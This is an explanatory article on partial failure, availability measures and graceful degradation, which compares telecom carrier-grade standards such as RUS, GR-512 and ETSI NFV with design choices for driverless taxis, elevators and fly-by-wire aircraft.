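# Carrier-grade reliability, graceful degradation and self-healing in autonomous systems

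## What partial failure means, and the terms used to measure it

Autonomous systems, such as driverless vehicles, robots and software agents, act without a person always ready to take over. In a partial failure, some of a system's parts stop working or malfunction while the others keep running. Graceful degradation means continuing to provide reduced but still useful and safe service. Self-healing means detecting, isolating and repairing a failure automatically, before any human acts. "Carrier grade" is an informal label for equipment reliable enough to serve a public telephone network.

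A small crash in Fremont, California, on October 28, 2021, illustrates the problem. A Pony.ai test car had just turned right with no human safety operator, according to IoT World Today's *Pony.ai Recalls Three Vehicles With Autonomous Driving software*. One of the car's diagnostic checks wrongly flagged a tiny rounding error as a mismatch in the car's location. The check shut down the driving system, and less than two and a half seconds later momentum carried the car into a street sign on the median. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), Pony.ai's account of the crash to the US road-safety regulator, lists no injuries and no other defect.

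When a check like this one trips, a moving car could keep driving, slow down in its lane, look for a place to pull over, or pass control to a second computer. If the car had really lost its position, driving on might have been the worst choice. Because it had not, almost any other response would have been better than switching off. The designers had to choose the response in advance, without knowing whether a tripped check would mean the car had really lost its position.

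### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, terms that are used interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is a flaw or a broken part. An error is the incorrect internal state that the fault causes. A failure occurs when the service the user receives departs from what it should be. A fault can lie dormant for a long time before some input or condition activates it.

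The fault in the Pony.ai car was a few lines of code that handled rounding badly and had been in software releases since July 2021. A rare combination of conditions activated it in October. The error was an internal result that gave the wrong position for the car. The failure was the shutdown, after which nothing was driving the car.

The chain also repeats at every level of a system, because the failure of a part is a fault in the whole that contains it. The diagnostic check failed when it raised a false alarm. That false alarm was a fault in the driving system and led to the shutdown. The shutdown was a fault in the car, and the collision followed. Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on where you draw the system boundary, and if a specification leaves that boundary vague, people will argue about it later.

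Telecom engineers use the same vocabulary. In 2015 ETSI, the European telecom standards body, published *Network Functions Virtualisation (NFV); Resiliency Requirements*, a specification for running telephone-network functions as software on ordinary servers. The specification takes its definitions of fault and failure from a work edited by Laprie.

Many errors never become failures. A program may overwrite a bad value before using it, or a redundant part may supply the right one. Fault tolerance means designing a system to keep errors from becoming failures. When it only partly succeeds, some functions stop while others continue, and the system enters what Avižienis and colleagues call a degraded mode. Their examples are slow service, limited service and emergency service, and they expect the specification to identify such modes beforehand. Pony.ai's account mentions no mode between full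 driving and not driving at all.

A specification can be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues define failure relative to the system's purpose, so a machine can meet its specification and still fail its users. Often nobody notices the flaw in the specification until it has caused harm.

### Kinds of failure, and how long they last

In the simplest kind of failure, a system does not respond. Late on March 31, 2026, driverless taxis of Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, and could not move. A traffic police officer said at least 100 taxis had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

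A correct answer can be useless if it arrives late. Self-driving cars that ask a remote human assistant for help may have to wait in a queue. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the robotaxi company Waymo cited a surge in such requests to explain its disruptions during the city's December 2025 blackout.

A system can also fail by responding promptly with the wrong answer, as a robotaxi run by the company Cruise did on October 2, 2023. An impact with another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path, and the robotaxi struck her. Fortune (2023) reported from Cruise's filings that the software classed the crash as a side collision and commanded the car to pull over out of traffic, which dragged her along.

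Wrong answers are the hardest of these to catch, since a component that stops also stops producing output. A silent failure is one that produces plausible but wrong output and raises no alarm. (In the older literature, Avižienis and colleagues use "silent" for a system that emits nothing, and would call this case "unsignaled".) The monitors that engineers add to catch such failures can themselves fail, either by missing a real loss or, as Pony.ai's check did, by signalling one that has not occurred.

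Failures also differ in how long their causes persist. A burnt-out circuit is a permanent fault because it stays broken until someone replaces it. A burst of electromagnetic radiation that corrupts a value in memory is a transient fault, and nothing remains to repair once the value is rewritten. Intermittent faults come and go, so they can be gone by the time the vehicle reaches the workshop. Avižienis and colleagues give the examples of memory chips that fail only with certain patterns of data and timing errors that occur only when the load passes some level.

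The distinction determines the remedy, because retrying clears a transient fault but not a permanent one. The flaw in Pony.ai's code was permanent, but so rarely active that it would have looked transient from outside. A restart might well have returned the car to normal without removing the flaw. Pony.ai's engineers removed it by rewriting the check that evening, and updated all the affected vehicles the next day.

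### Reliability, availability and safety

This section illustrates the measures with an invented fleet of 800 driverless taxis, and all the numbers for it are invented too. Each taxi has two computers, either of which can drive it, and a mobile-network link to a remote-assistance desk, where 20 people serve the whole fleet. Each computer runs for an average of 4,000 hours before it fails, and the average repair takes 4 hours. Waymo's real fleet had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

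Reliability is the continuity of correct service. ETSI makes it a probability: the chance that an item performs its function under stated conditions for a given time. If failures strike at a constant average rate, the chance of getting through *t* hours without one is

R(t) = e^(−t / mean time to failure).

A taxi computer thus has a 99.75% chance of running for a ten-hour shift without failing, and about an 11% chance of running for a year without failing. The operators of a fleet with 1,600 of these computers running round the clock would see nearly ten computer failures a day.

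Availability is readiness for correct service, or the share of time for which the service is usable:

availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to repair).

For one taxi computer this gives 4,000 / 4,004, or 99.9%. The computer will probably fail within the year, but its availability is high because repairs are quick. Engineers count availability in "nines", so 99.9% is three nines. The last column of the table applies each level to whole taxis in the fleet of 800.

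| Availability | Nines | Downtime per year, in minutes | Average number of taxis out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | two | 5,256 (about 3.7 days) | 8 |
| 99.9% | three | 526 (about 8.8 hours) | 0.8 |
| 99.99% | four | 52.6 | 0.08 |
| 99.999% | five | 5.3 | 0.008 |
| 99.9999% | six | 0.5 (about 32 seconds) | 0.0008 |

Repair time should be measured from the start of the failure, including the time before anyone or anything detects it. ETSI also distinguishes the moment when a service could resume from the later moment when the operator's policy lets users back in, and counts the wait between them as restoration time. A taxi with a new computer is therefore still out of service while it waits in the depot for clearance. Operators often leave planned maintenance out of the calculation, which makes the result look better.

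"Usable" needs a definition too. ETSI describes an operator that lacks the capacity for video calls and instead offers voice with a still picture of the participants. Whether time spent in this mode counts as available depends on thresholds that someone must specify beforehand.

An availability figure doesn't show how often a service fails or how long each failure lasts. A service that drops out for one second in every thousand has three nines, and so does one that runs all year except for a single outage of almost nine hours. A person on the telephone might tolerate the one-second gaps, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 14 metres during each one. Halving the repair time improves availability exactly as much as doubling the time between failures, but only doubling the time between failures reduces how often a car's computer stops in traffic.

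The table's last column also doesn't show whether taxis fail separately or together. An average of 0.08 taxis out of service could mean that a single taxi is missing about 8% of the time, which nobody would notice, or that all 800 stop together for 53 minutes once a year. ETSI describes network-wide outages as unacceptable to telephone operators, whatever the average.

Safety is separate from both measures. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic systems, defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk. Neither definition requires the system to do anything useful, so a taxi locked in its garage is about as safe as possible even though its availability is zero.

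### When stopping is not safe

Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that can conflict. The conflict is mild in a telephone exchange, because a switch that stops loses calls but does little other harm unless one of them was an emergency call. Engineers can therefore concentrate on getting the switch running again.

A taxi that stops can still block the road. On March 1, 2026, a stopped Waymo car blocked a street in Austin for about a minute while an ambulance responding to a mass shooting tried to pass. Emergency officials said the incident did not affect the overall response, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes during the San Francisco blackout.

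Moving can be worse than stopping in place. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to make things safer. The car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state to which a driverless vehicle brings itself when it cannot continue its trip. Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA describes software that chose between pulling over and staying put based on who was involved in the collision, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. So neither "always stop at once" nor "always clear the road" works as a rule, and the right choice depends on information that the crash or the fault may have made unreliable.

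Engineers use two terms for the basic alternatives. A fail-safe system stops in a harmless state after a fault. A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential function. The words are less settled than they sound. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found no established normative definitions and a good deal of contradiction among published ones. They propose a stricter scheme that asks, for a given combination of faults *f*, whether the system stays safe and whether it still provides its function:

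- o(f) = 1 if it is safe and provides its function;
- o(f) = 0 if it is safe but no longer provides its function;
- o(f) = −1 otherwise.

A system with a value of 0 is fail-safe for those faults, and one with a value of −1 is fail-unsafe. If the value is 1, the classification depends on how the remaining performance compares with that of a fault-free system. Only a system that loses no performance is fail-operational; one that continues below its normal performance is "fail-degraded", like a car engine that runs at reduced speed to get the driver home. Hermann Kopetz, in his work on real-time systems, uses "fail-operational" more loosely, requiring only "a minimal level of service". His sense fits a taxi better, since a car does not need its full speed to get clear of a junction. A buyer should still ask which sense a supplier means.

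They argue, more usefully, that these labels apply to a system together with a stated set of faults. For example, a hypothetical taxi may be fail-operational when it loses one of its two computers but not when it loses both. A single combination of faults that the designers did not cover invalidates the label for the whole system.

The label also depends on whether it describes a component or the whole system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of electronic steering with two motors. If one motor breaks and no longer exerts any force, that motor is fail-safe. If the other can supply all the force required, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. Switching off may be harmless for a computer, but the safe state has to be a state of the thing the computer controls, which in the Pony.ai shutdown was a moving car.

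Even a stopped car may not be in a safe state. Stolte and colleagues point out that one ISO technical report treats the minimal risk condition as merely the state that the vehicle's safety mechanisms can reach, which may still carry more risk than is acceptable. One example is a car that stops across an ambulance's route.

ETSI requires every software network function to have a defined behaviour for when it loses contact with the program that manages it. The function may keep its current configuration and wait, or switch to a fail-safe one. Designers of a driverless taxi face the same decision about what it should do when it loses its mobile link, and with it the assistance desk, but the taxi may be in the middle of a junction when this happens.

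## What carrier-grade standards require

No single standard defines "carrier grade", though the term is usually associated with 99.999% availability. Several bodies wrote the documents behind it, for different purposes: a US government specification for rural telephone exchanges, Bellcore's requirements for the American regional telephone companies, an industry quality standard called TL 9000, the standards for optical networks, and ETSI's specification for telephone networks that run as software. They limit how long a single line or a whole exchange may be out of service, how many calls may fail and how long service may take to return, and none of the limits in this section is exactly 99.999%.

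### A specification for rural exchanges

The Rural Utilities Service's *RUS general specification for digital, stored program controlled central office equipment* (2012) sets conditions for the digital switch in a telephone exchange, the building where a town's lines meet. The agency, part of the US Department of Agriculture, lends money to rural telephone companies. With few exceptions, it lends only for equipment on its list of accepted products, which gives manufacturers a reason to comply.

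The expected downtime of an individual line may not exceed 30 minutes a year, which is an availability of 99.994%. This includes downtime from hardware faults, software faults and staff mistakes. Total outages of the exchange may add up to no more than one hour in 20 years, or three minutes a year, which is an availability of 99.9994%. Technicians' travel time to the site does not count toward the line limit, or toward the limit on total outages if the exchange has no staff of its own.

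A separate limit applies to calls. In the acceptance test for a new type of switch, no more than two calls in 10,000 may fail, so at least 99.98% must succeed. Because this limit is a share of calls, it cannot be converted into minutes of downtime. Misdirected calls and calls that the switch cuts off early count as failures, so the test can detect incorrect handling as well as a lack of response.

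The test's load box, a machine that places calls automatically, needs only ten lines and ten numbers to call, and the switch carries no other traffic. If a part breaks during the test, the testers repair it and restart the count from zero. A pass therefore shows that a healthy, lightly loaded switch handles calls correctly. It does not show what happens to calls in progress when a part breaks, or how the switch performs in the busiest hour of the day, for which bidders supply separate data.

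The two downtime limits are design targets, and the manufacturer calculates an exchange's expected downtime to show that the design meets them. An acceptance test is far too short to demonstrate either limit statistically.

The limit on circuit board failures is surprisingly loose. Up to 1% of an exchange's boards may fail each month for the first three months, and up to 0.5% a month after that. In a hypothetical exchange with 400 boards, two boards could fail every month, or about 480 over 20 years, while the exchange as a whole was down for a total of one hour. The agency evidently expected parts to fail regularly and wanted a switch that would keep working when they did.

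These limits are still law. *Telecommunications Policies on Specifications, Acceptable Materials, and Standard Contract Forms* listed the same figures on July 8, 2026, in eCFR, the US government's online copy of the regulations. The same section specifies how fast a subscriber's rotary dial may turn, so the fact that it remains in force is weak evidence that anyone still buys new exchanges under it.

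### Bellcore's limits on hardware

Bellcore, later Telcordia, was the research company that served the regional telephone companies after the break-up of the Bell System in 1984. Its reliability standard for switches, GR-512, is a commercial document, and the hardware limits given here come from a manufacturer's sales literature, Excel Switching Corporation's *Reliability Statement*. The statement compares Excel's switches with GR-512, using an analysis that Bellcore did in 1998 at Excel's request. Bellcore predicted that the switches would meet every hardware limit, based on a model and on failure rates that Excel supplied.

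Hardware faults may put all of a switch's digital trunks (the high-capacity lines that join it to other switches) out of action for at most 24 seconds (0.4 minutes) a year. A single termination, the point where one trunk enters the switch, may be down for at most 12 minutes a year. A signalling link, which carries the messages that set up and end calls, may be down for at most 35 minutes a year.

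A second source partly confirms these figures. CableLabs, the cable television industry's research body, first issued its *VoIP Availability and Reliability Model for the PacketCable Architecture Technical Report* in 2000. The 2019 version uses a limit of 28 minutes of downtime a year for a local switch, taken from an earlier edition of GR-512. That is close to the rural limit of 30 minutes for a line. It is also compatible with the 12 minutes per termination, because the manufacturer's figure covers only hardware and the total must also allow for software and human error. The 24-second limit on total loss has no second source.

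GR-512 also limits how often hardware may cut off a call in progress, almost certainly to one cut-off in 100,000 hours of conversation. The manufacturer's paper has a table that gives the limit as 0.00001 cut-offs per hour, but its text gives the unit as cut-offs per billion hours of conversation. Only the table's unit makes sense, because the paper lists failure rates of a few thousand per billion hours for single circuit cards, and a switch built from such cards could not achieve a cut-off rate hundreds of millions of times lower.

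CableLabs gives a limit of one cut-off in 8,000 calls from all causes within the system, taken from another 1987 Bellcore document. For a typical three-minute call, that is one cut-off in 400 hours of conversation. If this limit and the hardware limit apply to the same equipment, hardware may cause only one in 250 of the permitted cut-offs.

### How long an interruption may last

Yearly downtime depends on which interruptions count. TL 9000, the telecom industry's quality-management standard, sets the threshold at 15 seconds, according to ETSI. An interruption at least that long is an outage, whether a fault or scheduled maintenance caused it. Counting scheduled maintenance is stricter than the common practice of excluding it, but the threshold leaves shorter interruptions unrecorded. A switch that restarted every hour and took 14 seconds to come back would be down for 34 hours a year but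 record no downtime.

ETSI does not consider a single threshold suitable for all services. It estimates that people on a voice call will tolerate five or six seconds of interruption, while a video stream can withstand 10 to 15 seconds and a file transfer about 25. Some private-network connections must recover in less than a second or the network tears them down. The specification therefore divides services into three availability levels, each with its own recovery time and suggestion for spare equipment.

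| Level | Typical users | Example recovery time | Suggested spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency services; the operator's own control traffic | 5–6 seconds | A duplicate for each unit, on the same site, with instantaneous switchover |
| 2 | Large companies; other network operators | 10–15 seconds | A standby for each unit, some on site and some elsewhere |
| 3 | The general public | 20–25 seconds | One standby shared by several units, mostly elsewhere |

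The recovery times are only examples, and ETSI does not assign an availability percentage to any level. An interruption shorter than the threshold does not count as downtime, just as under TL 9000.

The levels also don't match the estimates of users' patience well, because they sort traffic mainly by how important the customer is, while patience depends on what the customer is doing. An ordinary person's internet call belongs to level 3, where a 20-second interruption need not count as an outage, even though the caller would have hung up long before then. ETSI partly addresses this by asking operators to restore real-time services before data within each level.

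Optical networks have a much shorter limit. Under the SONET and SDH standards for sending telephone traffic over fibre, equipment has up to 10 milliseconds to detect a broken fibre and another 50 to switch the traffic to a spare path. The international standard for fibre rings applies the 50-millisecond limit only to rings of less than 1,200 kilometres with no other fault present. Bellcore's analysis for Excel Switching Corporation counted a call as cut off only if the failure lasted more than 60 milliseconds, presumably so that a successful switch to the spare path would not count against the equipment.

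The thresholds measured in seconds are based on how long telephone callers will wait, and they do not carry over to vehicles. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 80 metres in six seconds, more than 200 metres in 15 seconds and about 70 centimetres in 50 milliseconds. The 50-millisecond limit for optical networks is the more relevant precedent for a taxi's driving computer, though the right figure depends on speed, traffic and what the car can do without the computer.

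### From dedicated machines to shared servers

Telephone companies traditionally bought each network function as a purpose-built machine. When these functions become programs on shared servers, the service has to be at least as available as before, even though an ordinary server may be less reliable than the machine it replaced. ETSI describes this change as a move "from design for uptime to design for failure".

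The servers form a pool. When one fails, management software restarts its functions on another, and a technician replaces the failed server at the next routine maintenance visit. Recovery time therefore no longer includes hardware repair. For a rural exchange with no staff, the technician's journey could easily have been the longest part of an outage.

Pooling servers introduces new kinds of failure. A program called a hypervisor divides each server among several functions, and if it fails, all of those functions fail too. The management software can become a single point of failure, a part whose loss alone stops the service, if running functions depend on it. ETSI also warns that mechanisms engineers add for resilience often make the whole system less resilient, because they make it more complicated.

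Engineers also have to decide which layer is responsible for recovery. ONAP's *VNF Resiliency*, a set of guidelines for network software, puts the responsibility on the network function itself, which must achieve high availability without relying on the cloud underneath. ETSI allows arrangements ranging from a function that keeps its traditional pair of active and standby copies to one that supplies a script and leaves recovery to the management software. A robotaxi company has to make this decision both for its dispatch programs, which can move between servers in a data centre, and for its taxis, which have only their onboard computers when they are in traffic.

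A reseller's catalogue lists the 2015 edition of ETSI's specification as current. Later work has extended the framework around it. ETSI's *Report on NFV Resiliency for the Support of Network Slicing* (2019) covers networks that operators divide into separate virtual networks. Slides from ETSI (2024) show that the framework's fourth release added containers, a lighter way to package programs than virtual machines.

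### Does "five nines" describe any of this?

The table converts the limits into availabilities and adds 99.999% for comparison. The last row is CableLabs' figure for a complete long-distance call.

| Limit | Minutes per year | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| GR-512, loss of all digital trunks, hardware only | 0.4 | 99.99992% |
| Rural specification, total outage of the exchange | 3 | 99.9994% |
| *"Five nines"* | *5.3* | *99.999%* |
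| GR-512, one trunk termination, hardware only | 12 | 99.998% |
| GR-512, local switch | 28 | 99.995% |
| Rural specification, one line | 30 | 99.994% |
| GR-512, one signalling link, hardware only | 35 | 99.993% |
| Long-distance call, end to end | 315 | 99.94% |

Five nines (99.999% availability) is less strict than the limits for losing a whole telephone switch but stricter than the limits for losing one line. A claim of five nines may therefore be true of the switch as a whole without applying to each subscriber's line. CableLabs gives 99.99% as the "more well known value" for individual parts of the network.

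The exclusions from counted downtime matter more than the last nine in the availability figure. Excel Switching Corporation gives the repair times in Bellcore's model as three hours for a technician to arrive and 15 minutes to fix the fault. Suppose an unstaffed rural exchange fails completely four times in 20 years and each repair takes that long. The specification leaves out the travel time and counts only 15 minutes per failure, so the total is exactly the one hour allowed. The town has gone without telephones for 13 hours, an average of 39 minutes a year, which makes its availability 99.993%. Similarly, a single line could fail twice a year, be dead for six and a half hours, and still meet its limit of 30 minutes a year.

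Bellcore's model counts the journey, so its downtime figures are not comparable with the rural ones. It excludes the time it takes to load new software. The end-to-end model from CableLabs excludes wiring inside the house and power failures in the network that reaches the home, although CableLabs concedes that the backup batteries are unlikely to be perfectly reliable. An operator of driverless taxis that also excluded power failures could leave a city-wide blackout like San Francisco's out of its figures.

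Calculated availability depends on the assumed repair time. The adapter that connects a home telephone to the cable network is allowed 0.0025% unavailability, or about 13 minutes a year. CableLabs assumes a four-hour repair if the adapter is on an outside wall and 24 hours if it is indoors and a technician needs someone to open the door. To stay within the allowance, an outdoor adapter has to run for an average of 18 years between failures, and an indoor one for about 110. A manufacturer can therefore make the same adapter's calculated unavailability six times lower by assuming it is outdoors, which is presumably why vendors have to state the location they assumed.

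Average availability can hide a bad site. If an operator has 1,000 exchanges, and 999 run all year without a fault while one is down for three and a half days, the average downtime is five minutes per exchange. The operator can truthfully report five nines, even though the town served by the failed exchange had an availability of 99.04%. A design target has the same weakness, because it describes the expected downtime of a typical exchange and sets no limit for the worst one.

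Finally, a call passes through many pieces of equipment, and it needs all of them. If the parts fail independently, the availability of the chain is the product of theirs:

A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ ≈ 1 − (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ),

where each U is the unavailability of one part. The approximation works when the unavailabilities are small. In the long-distance model from CableLabs, the access line at each end contributes 0.01%, each local switch 0.005%, each connection to the long-distance network 0.005%, and the long-distance network itself 0.02%. The total is 0.06%, or more than five hours a year. If all seven parts had five nines, the call would still be unavailable for 37 minutes a year. The signalling network, without which nobody could place the call, has a separate budget outside this total.

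Companies usually quote the availability of the part they are responsible for. ETSI's *IP Cable Services for Multimedia Broadband Cable Networks; Availability and Reliability* (2003) points out that providers specify availability within their own networks, although their customers' services cross several. Similarly, a driverless taxi service may depend on one company for the computer, another for the mobile link and a third for the mapping data. The service can then be unavailable to a passenger even when every supplier meets its contract.

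### What the separate limits catch

This criticism of the slogan is fair, but it applies less to the documents, which never rely on one percentage. They set separate limits on the frequency, duration and extent of failures, and a design that gets around one limit often violates another.

A switch that restarts every hour and returns within 14 seconds records no downtime under the 15-second rule. But if each restart drops the calls in progress, about one in 20 three-minute calls will be cut off, against a limit of one in 8,000. Another 39 in 10,000 call attempts will fail because they are made during a restart. CableLabs allows five in 10,000, averaged over the long term.

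The limit on failed attempts is also meant to account for when an outage happens. CableLabs gives the example of an operator that interrupts service for an upgrade during business hours. The upgrade adds the same yearly downtime as it would at three in the morning, so the availability figure gives the operator no reason to wait. But many more calls fail during the day, so a daytime upgrade uses up much more of the limit on failed attempts.

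The standards limit widespread outages more strictly than outages of a single line or termination. The Rural Utilities Service's limit for losing the whole exchange is ten times stricter than its limit for losing a line, and GR-512's limit for losing all the trunks is 30 times stricter than its limit for losing one termination. An exchange that went completely dead for 28 minutes every year would meet the rural limit of 30 minutes a year for each line. But it would accumulate more than nine hours of total outage in 20 years, and the limit is one hour.

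ETSI addresses the extent of a failure more directly with the failure impact fraction, the largest share of users or capacity that a single failure may affect. Suppose one program serves a million subscribers and has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. Replacing it with 20 programs that each serve 50,000 subscribers and have the same chance of failing leaves the expected number of affected subscribers at 10,000. But if the programs fail independently, each failure affects 5% of the subscribers instead of all of them. An operator enforces the fraction by capping the number of users on each copy of a program and having the management software start another copy when one is full.

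The combined limits still do not cap the length of the worst single outage, because the downtime figures are expected values and the recovery times only determine what counts as an outage. They also do little about one bad site among a thousand, unless the operator reports each site separately. The defence is sound for a buyer who enforces all the limits and measures them where the service is used, but it does not cover a supplier who quotes only "99.999%".

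A specification for the hypothetical fleet of 800 taxis could use this structure with different numbers. It would limit how long a single taxi can be out of service and set a much stricter limit for the whole fleet. It would also limit the share of trips that end early, and measure each outage from the moment of failure until the taxi is carrying passengers again. A failure impact fraction of 10% would mean that no single fault could stop more than 80 taxis, fewer than the 100 or more that stopped in Wuhan.

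The fleet's specification also has to limit where a failing taxi may stop and what it may do on the way there, because a stopped taxi can block a junction or an ambulance. The telephone documents offer no model for this limit, since their figures count only the time a line is out of service, regardless of where or how it failed.

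## Deciding what the system must still do after each failure

A limit on downtime does not tell a taxi's designers what the car should do in the second after its lidar fails (a lidar measures distances with laser pulses). They have to decide that in advance, for every part whose loss they can foresee. The work has five steps:

1. List the system's functions and mark the ones it must never lose.
2. List the parts that can fail, and work out which functions depend on each.
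3. Work out how soon harm could follow each loss, and set the time limit for the response accordingly.
4. Define a small number of degraded modes, with limits on what the system may do in each.
5. Write the conditions for entering each mode and for leaving it.

Designers who start at step 4 with whatever modes are easy to build usually end up with a single mode, "stop", for every failure.

### Functions and the parts they need

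The list of essential functions can be very short. In *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, Shelton and Koopman modelled an elevator's control system as a collection of sensors, motors and programs. They treat only three functions as critical, and answering the call buttons is not one of them: serving every floor, opening and closing the doors, and keeping the passengers safe. If the program that chooses the next floor fails, the elevator stops at every floor in turn, so passengers still reach their floors, but more slowly.

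They also classify parts by what happens when one fails. A function depends strongly on a part if losing that part always ends the function. It depends weakly on a part if losing that part ends the function only when certain other parts have also failed. The remaining parts are optional. The elevator depends strongly on its door motor but only weakly on the sensor at each floor, because a program can work out from a separate position sensor whether the elevator has reached that floor. The lights behind the buttons are optional.

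In the invented taxi, driving depends strongly on the steering, weakly on each of the two computers, and not at all on the passenger's screen. The weak dependencies are easy to neglect. When one computer fails, the passenger notices nothing, but driving then depends strongly on the other.

The same exercise works for a software agent. Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop, and the one requirement it must always meet is never to pay the same refund twice. If it loses access to the payment records, it can still explain the refund policy and record a customer's request, but it must not pay any refunds. This degraded mode must also prevent the agent from working from whatever records remain and presenting them as complete.

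### How much time there is

At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), a car covers 75 to 90 metres in telecom's strictest recovery time of five to six seconds, and 0.75 metres in the 50 milliseconds allowed in optical networks. A taxi's time limits have to be based on driving conditions rather than telecom standards.

Suppose the driving computer fails on a bend and the front wheels straighten. After *t* seconds, a car moving at speed *v* on a bend of radius *R* has drifted from its path by about v²t²/2R. If there is a clearance *d* between the car and the edge of its lane, the car leaves the lane after

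t = √(2Rd) / v.

For a radius of 100 metres and a clearance of 0.6 metres, the time is 0.73 seconds at 15 metres per second and 2.2 seconds at 5 metres per second. On an empty, straight road, the same fault might do no harm for several seconds. The designers have to design for the worst road they let the taxi drive on.

Stopping distance also limits how late braking can start. A car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* needs v²/2a to stop, so with an obstacle at distance *D*, it must start braking within (D − v²/2a)/v seconds. A May 2026 proposal to amend the new UN rules on automated driving, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), pairs an automatic stop after a fault with a deceleration of 4 m/s². (UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the forum that writes vehicle rules.) At that rate, a taxi travelling at 15 metres per second needs 28 metres and almost four seconds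 to stop. If the obstacle is 40 metres away, the taxi must start braking within 0.8 seconds. Braking twice as hard extends this to 1.7 seconds, but makes the car behind more likely to hit the taxi.

ISO 26262 calls this kind of limit the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The 2018 edition splits the response into detection time and reaction time, which together must fit inside the interval. For the bend, the designers might allow 0.2 seconds to detect that the first computer has gone silent, 0.1 seconds to hand over to the second, and 0.2 seconds for the steering to respond. That leaves a margin of 0.23 seconds. The interval is set for each hazard rather than each part, so the same computer has a very different limit for unlocking the doors.

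A taxi cannot stop or park in 0.73 seconds, so the standard also allows for emergency operation, a temporary state between the fault and the safe state, with its own time limit. The invented fleet shows how to choose that limit. Its 1,600 computers fail about 3,500 times a year. If every affected taxi carried on for another five hours on its remaining computer, that computer would also fail in about four cases a year. Parking every affected taxi within ten minutes would reduce this to about one case in seven years. Both figures assume that the two computers fail independently.

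Slowing down makes almost every limit easier to meet. A taxi that slows from 15 to 5 metres per second has three times as long before it leaves the lane on the bend and needs a ninth of the distance to stop. Most degraded modes for vehicles should therefore begin with a speed limit.

### Grades of service and pre-emption

ETSI's specification for software-based telephone networks defines "grades of service". A video call has three: video with voice, a still image with voice, and voice alone. Web browsing has two, since a browser can drop everything except text and images. An ordinary voice call has only one.

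The specification gives an example of how a network might step down through these grades. In normal conditions, every service runs. When the network is overloaded, the operator stops online games and gives their capacity to financial transactions and video calls. Under heavier overload, the video calls become voice calls with still images. In a disaster, the operator can stop the video service and give all its capacity to emergency voice calls. Financial transactions may stop too, depending on the operator's policy, even though they normally share the highest availability level with emergency calls. Because a service's priority can change with the situation, designers need a ranking for each situation they plan for.

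A similar choice arises when a server fails and the others lack room for its programs. The management software can move as many programs as will fit, which ETSI calls regression. Alternatively, it can suspend less important programs on a healthy server and move all the programs from the failed one, which is called pre-emption. With pre-emption, a customer can lose a working service because another customer's server failed. According to the specification, the service contract should state whether the operator may do this.

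The taxi fleet's assistance desk has only 20 people, so it needs such a rule. A taxi stopped in a junction should pre-empt one waiting at the kerb, even if an operator is already helping the second taxi.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Grades of service help when capacity runs short, but only if the remaining software works correctly. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for software that keeps running but may be wrong. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly, and a decision module that chooses between them.

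Engineers begin by calculating the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring the system to safety without breaking any limit on the way. For a system with linear equations of motion, the region can take the form

xᵀPx ≤ 1,

where *x* describes how far the system is from its safe resting state and *P* is a matrix that comes from the stability analysis of the simple controller. While the system runs, the decision module repeatedly checks whether it will still be inside the region at the next check. If not, the simple controller takes over now.

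Braking is a one-dimensional example. Suppose the simple controller only brakes, at 4 m/s², and the module checks every 0.1 seconds. At 15 metres per second, the car needs 28.1 metres to stop and covers 1.5 metres between checks. The module therefore switches to the simple controller when the clear road ahead falls to 29.6 metres. It can be simple enough to verify because it doesn't have to evaluate the complex controller's planned action.

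Sha's article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) cites the Boeing 777 as a real example. The aircraft has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses the older, simpler control laws of the Boeing 747. The aircraft is meant to stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

The guarantee depends on accurate measurements. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the measured distance to the obstacle is wrong, and both controllers will drive into her. The method also needs a safe state that a simple controller can reach. A simple controller can brake within the lane, but crossing a cycle lane to reach a parking space requires most of the perception software that the designers were trying not to rely on. Simplex therefore tends to favour stopping in the lane.

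### Aircraft that give up protections in stages

An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers have to make sure the pilot keeps some control through every failure they can foresee. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers interpret the pilot's stick movements, do this with a series of control laws.

In normal law the computers prevent the pilot from overstressing the aircraft, stalling it, flying too fast, or pitching or banking too steeply. After certain failures they switch to alternate law, which keeps the protection against overstress but removes or weakens the others. In direct law the control surfaces follow the stick, with no protections. If all the computers fail on an A320, the pilots can still move the rudder and trim the tail mechanically. This backup is meant to hold the aircraft steady while they restart the computers.

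Each step down needs fewer working sensors and computers, and more skill from the pilots. Dropping a protection can be safer than keeping it, because a computer that limits the aircraft's movements according to its airspeed could do serious harm if the airspeed reading were wrong. The scheme works only because trained people can take over the lost functions. A driverless taxi has nobody to do this, except perhaps a remote operator who may be busy with another car.

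### Specifying and measuring what remains

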